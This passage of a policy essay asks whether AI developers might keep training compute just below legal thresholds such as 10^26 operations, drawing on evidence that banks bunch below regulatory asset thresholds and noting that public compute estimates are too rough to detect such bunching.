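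A model's training compute can only go up. If a legislature lowered its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, a developer could stop offering a model that now exceeded it, but couldn't undo the training or recall weights it had already published. This matters little for a report due at release, because older models are already out. Where duties last as long as a model is in use, as in the EU, a law that lowers the threshold also needs a provision for existing models. The swap rule didn't need such a provision because every firm had a year to bring its notional value below the new threshold.

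### Staying just under a threshold

There is good evidence that banks limit their growth to stay below regulatory thresholds. The Dodd-Frank Act imposed several new requirements at $10 billion in assets. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, examined quarterly observations of banks with between $9 billion and $10 billion. Before the Act, 25 of 167 observations (15 percent) came just before a bank crossed $10 billion and stayed above it for a year, compared with 16 of 217 (7 percent) afterwards. The blog reported no similar shift in the size of banks between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion, so a general slowdown in growth is an unlikely explanation.

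The Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to lend in poorer neighbourhoods, is another example. In the mid-1990s, regulators began scrutinising banks with more than $250 million in assets more closely. Researchers who studied the change report in a LexBlog summary that banks bunched just below $250 million from 1996 to 2004. They found no bunching there from 1986 to 1993, before the threshold existed, and none at $150 million or $350 million, which had no legal significance.

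Bunching also lets a regulator check what firms say the rules cost them. A bank that stays small gives up profit, so the growth banks forgo shows roughly what they would pay to avoid the rules. Alvero, Ando and Xiao used this reasoning in *Watch What They Do* to estimate that the rules at $10 billion cost banks the equivalent of a 0.41 percent tax on annual profits, and that those at $50 billion added 0.11 percent. These costs are substantial but well below the banks' own estimates.

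The evidence for swap dealers is weaker than for the banks and consists mainly of firms' own accounts and the CFTC's predictions. It is still plausible that some dealers limited their dealing to stay under the threshold, since they face the same kind of choice as the banks and can adjust their totals more easily.

A developer whose planned training run is only slightly over a threshold could also get under it with little loss of capability. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, cutting a run from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to just under 10^26 produces a model about five weeks behind the one the full run would have produced. A developer planning 10^27 operations would fall more than a year behind by making its run that small. Any bunching just below the threshold is therefore likely to come from developers with runs near it, not from those with the largest budgets.

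The public figures are too rough to show whether this is happening. Banks report their assets precisely enough for a researcher to tell $9.9 billion from $10.1 billion, but outside estimates of training compute can easily be wrong by a factor of two. An error that large could make a model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations look like one trained with 1.4 × 10^26. Developers' own totals would be precise enough, but most companies keep them secret.

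Anthropic's disclosure isn't good evidence of bunching either. Some of its models were well below 10^26, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, and a developer trying only to avoid SB 53 would have had no reason to stay so far below that threshold. Anthropic has also asked for a threshold of 10^25, which a company that had designed its models to stay under 10^26 would be unlikely to do.
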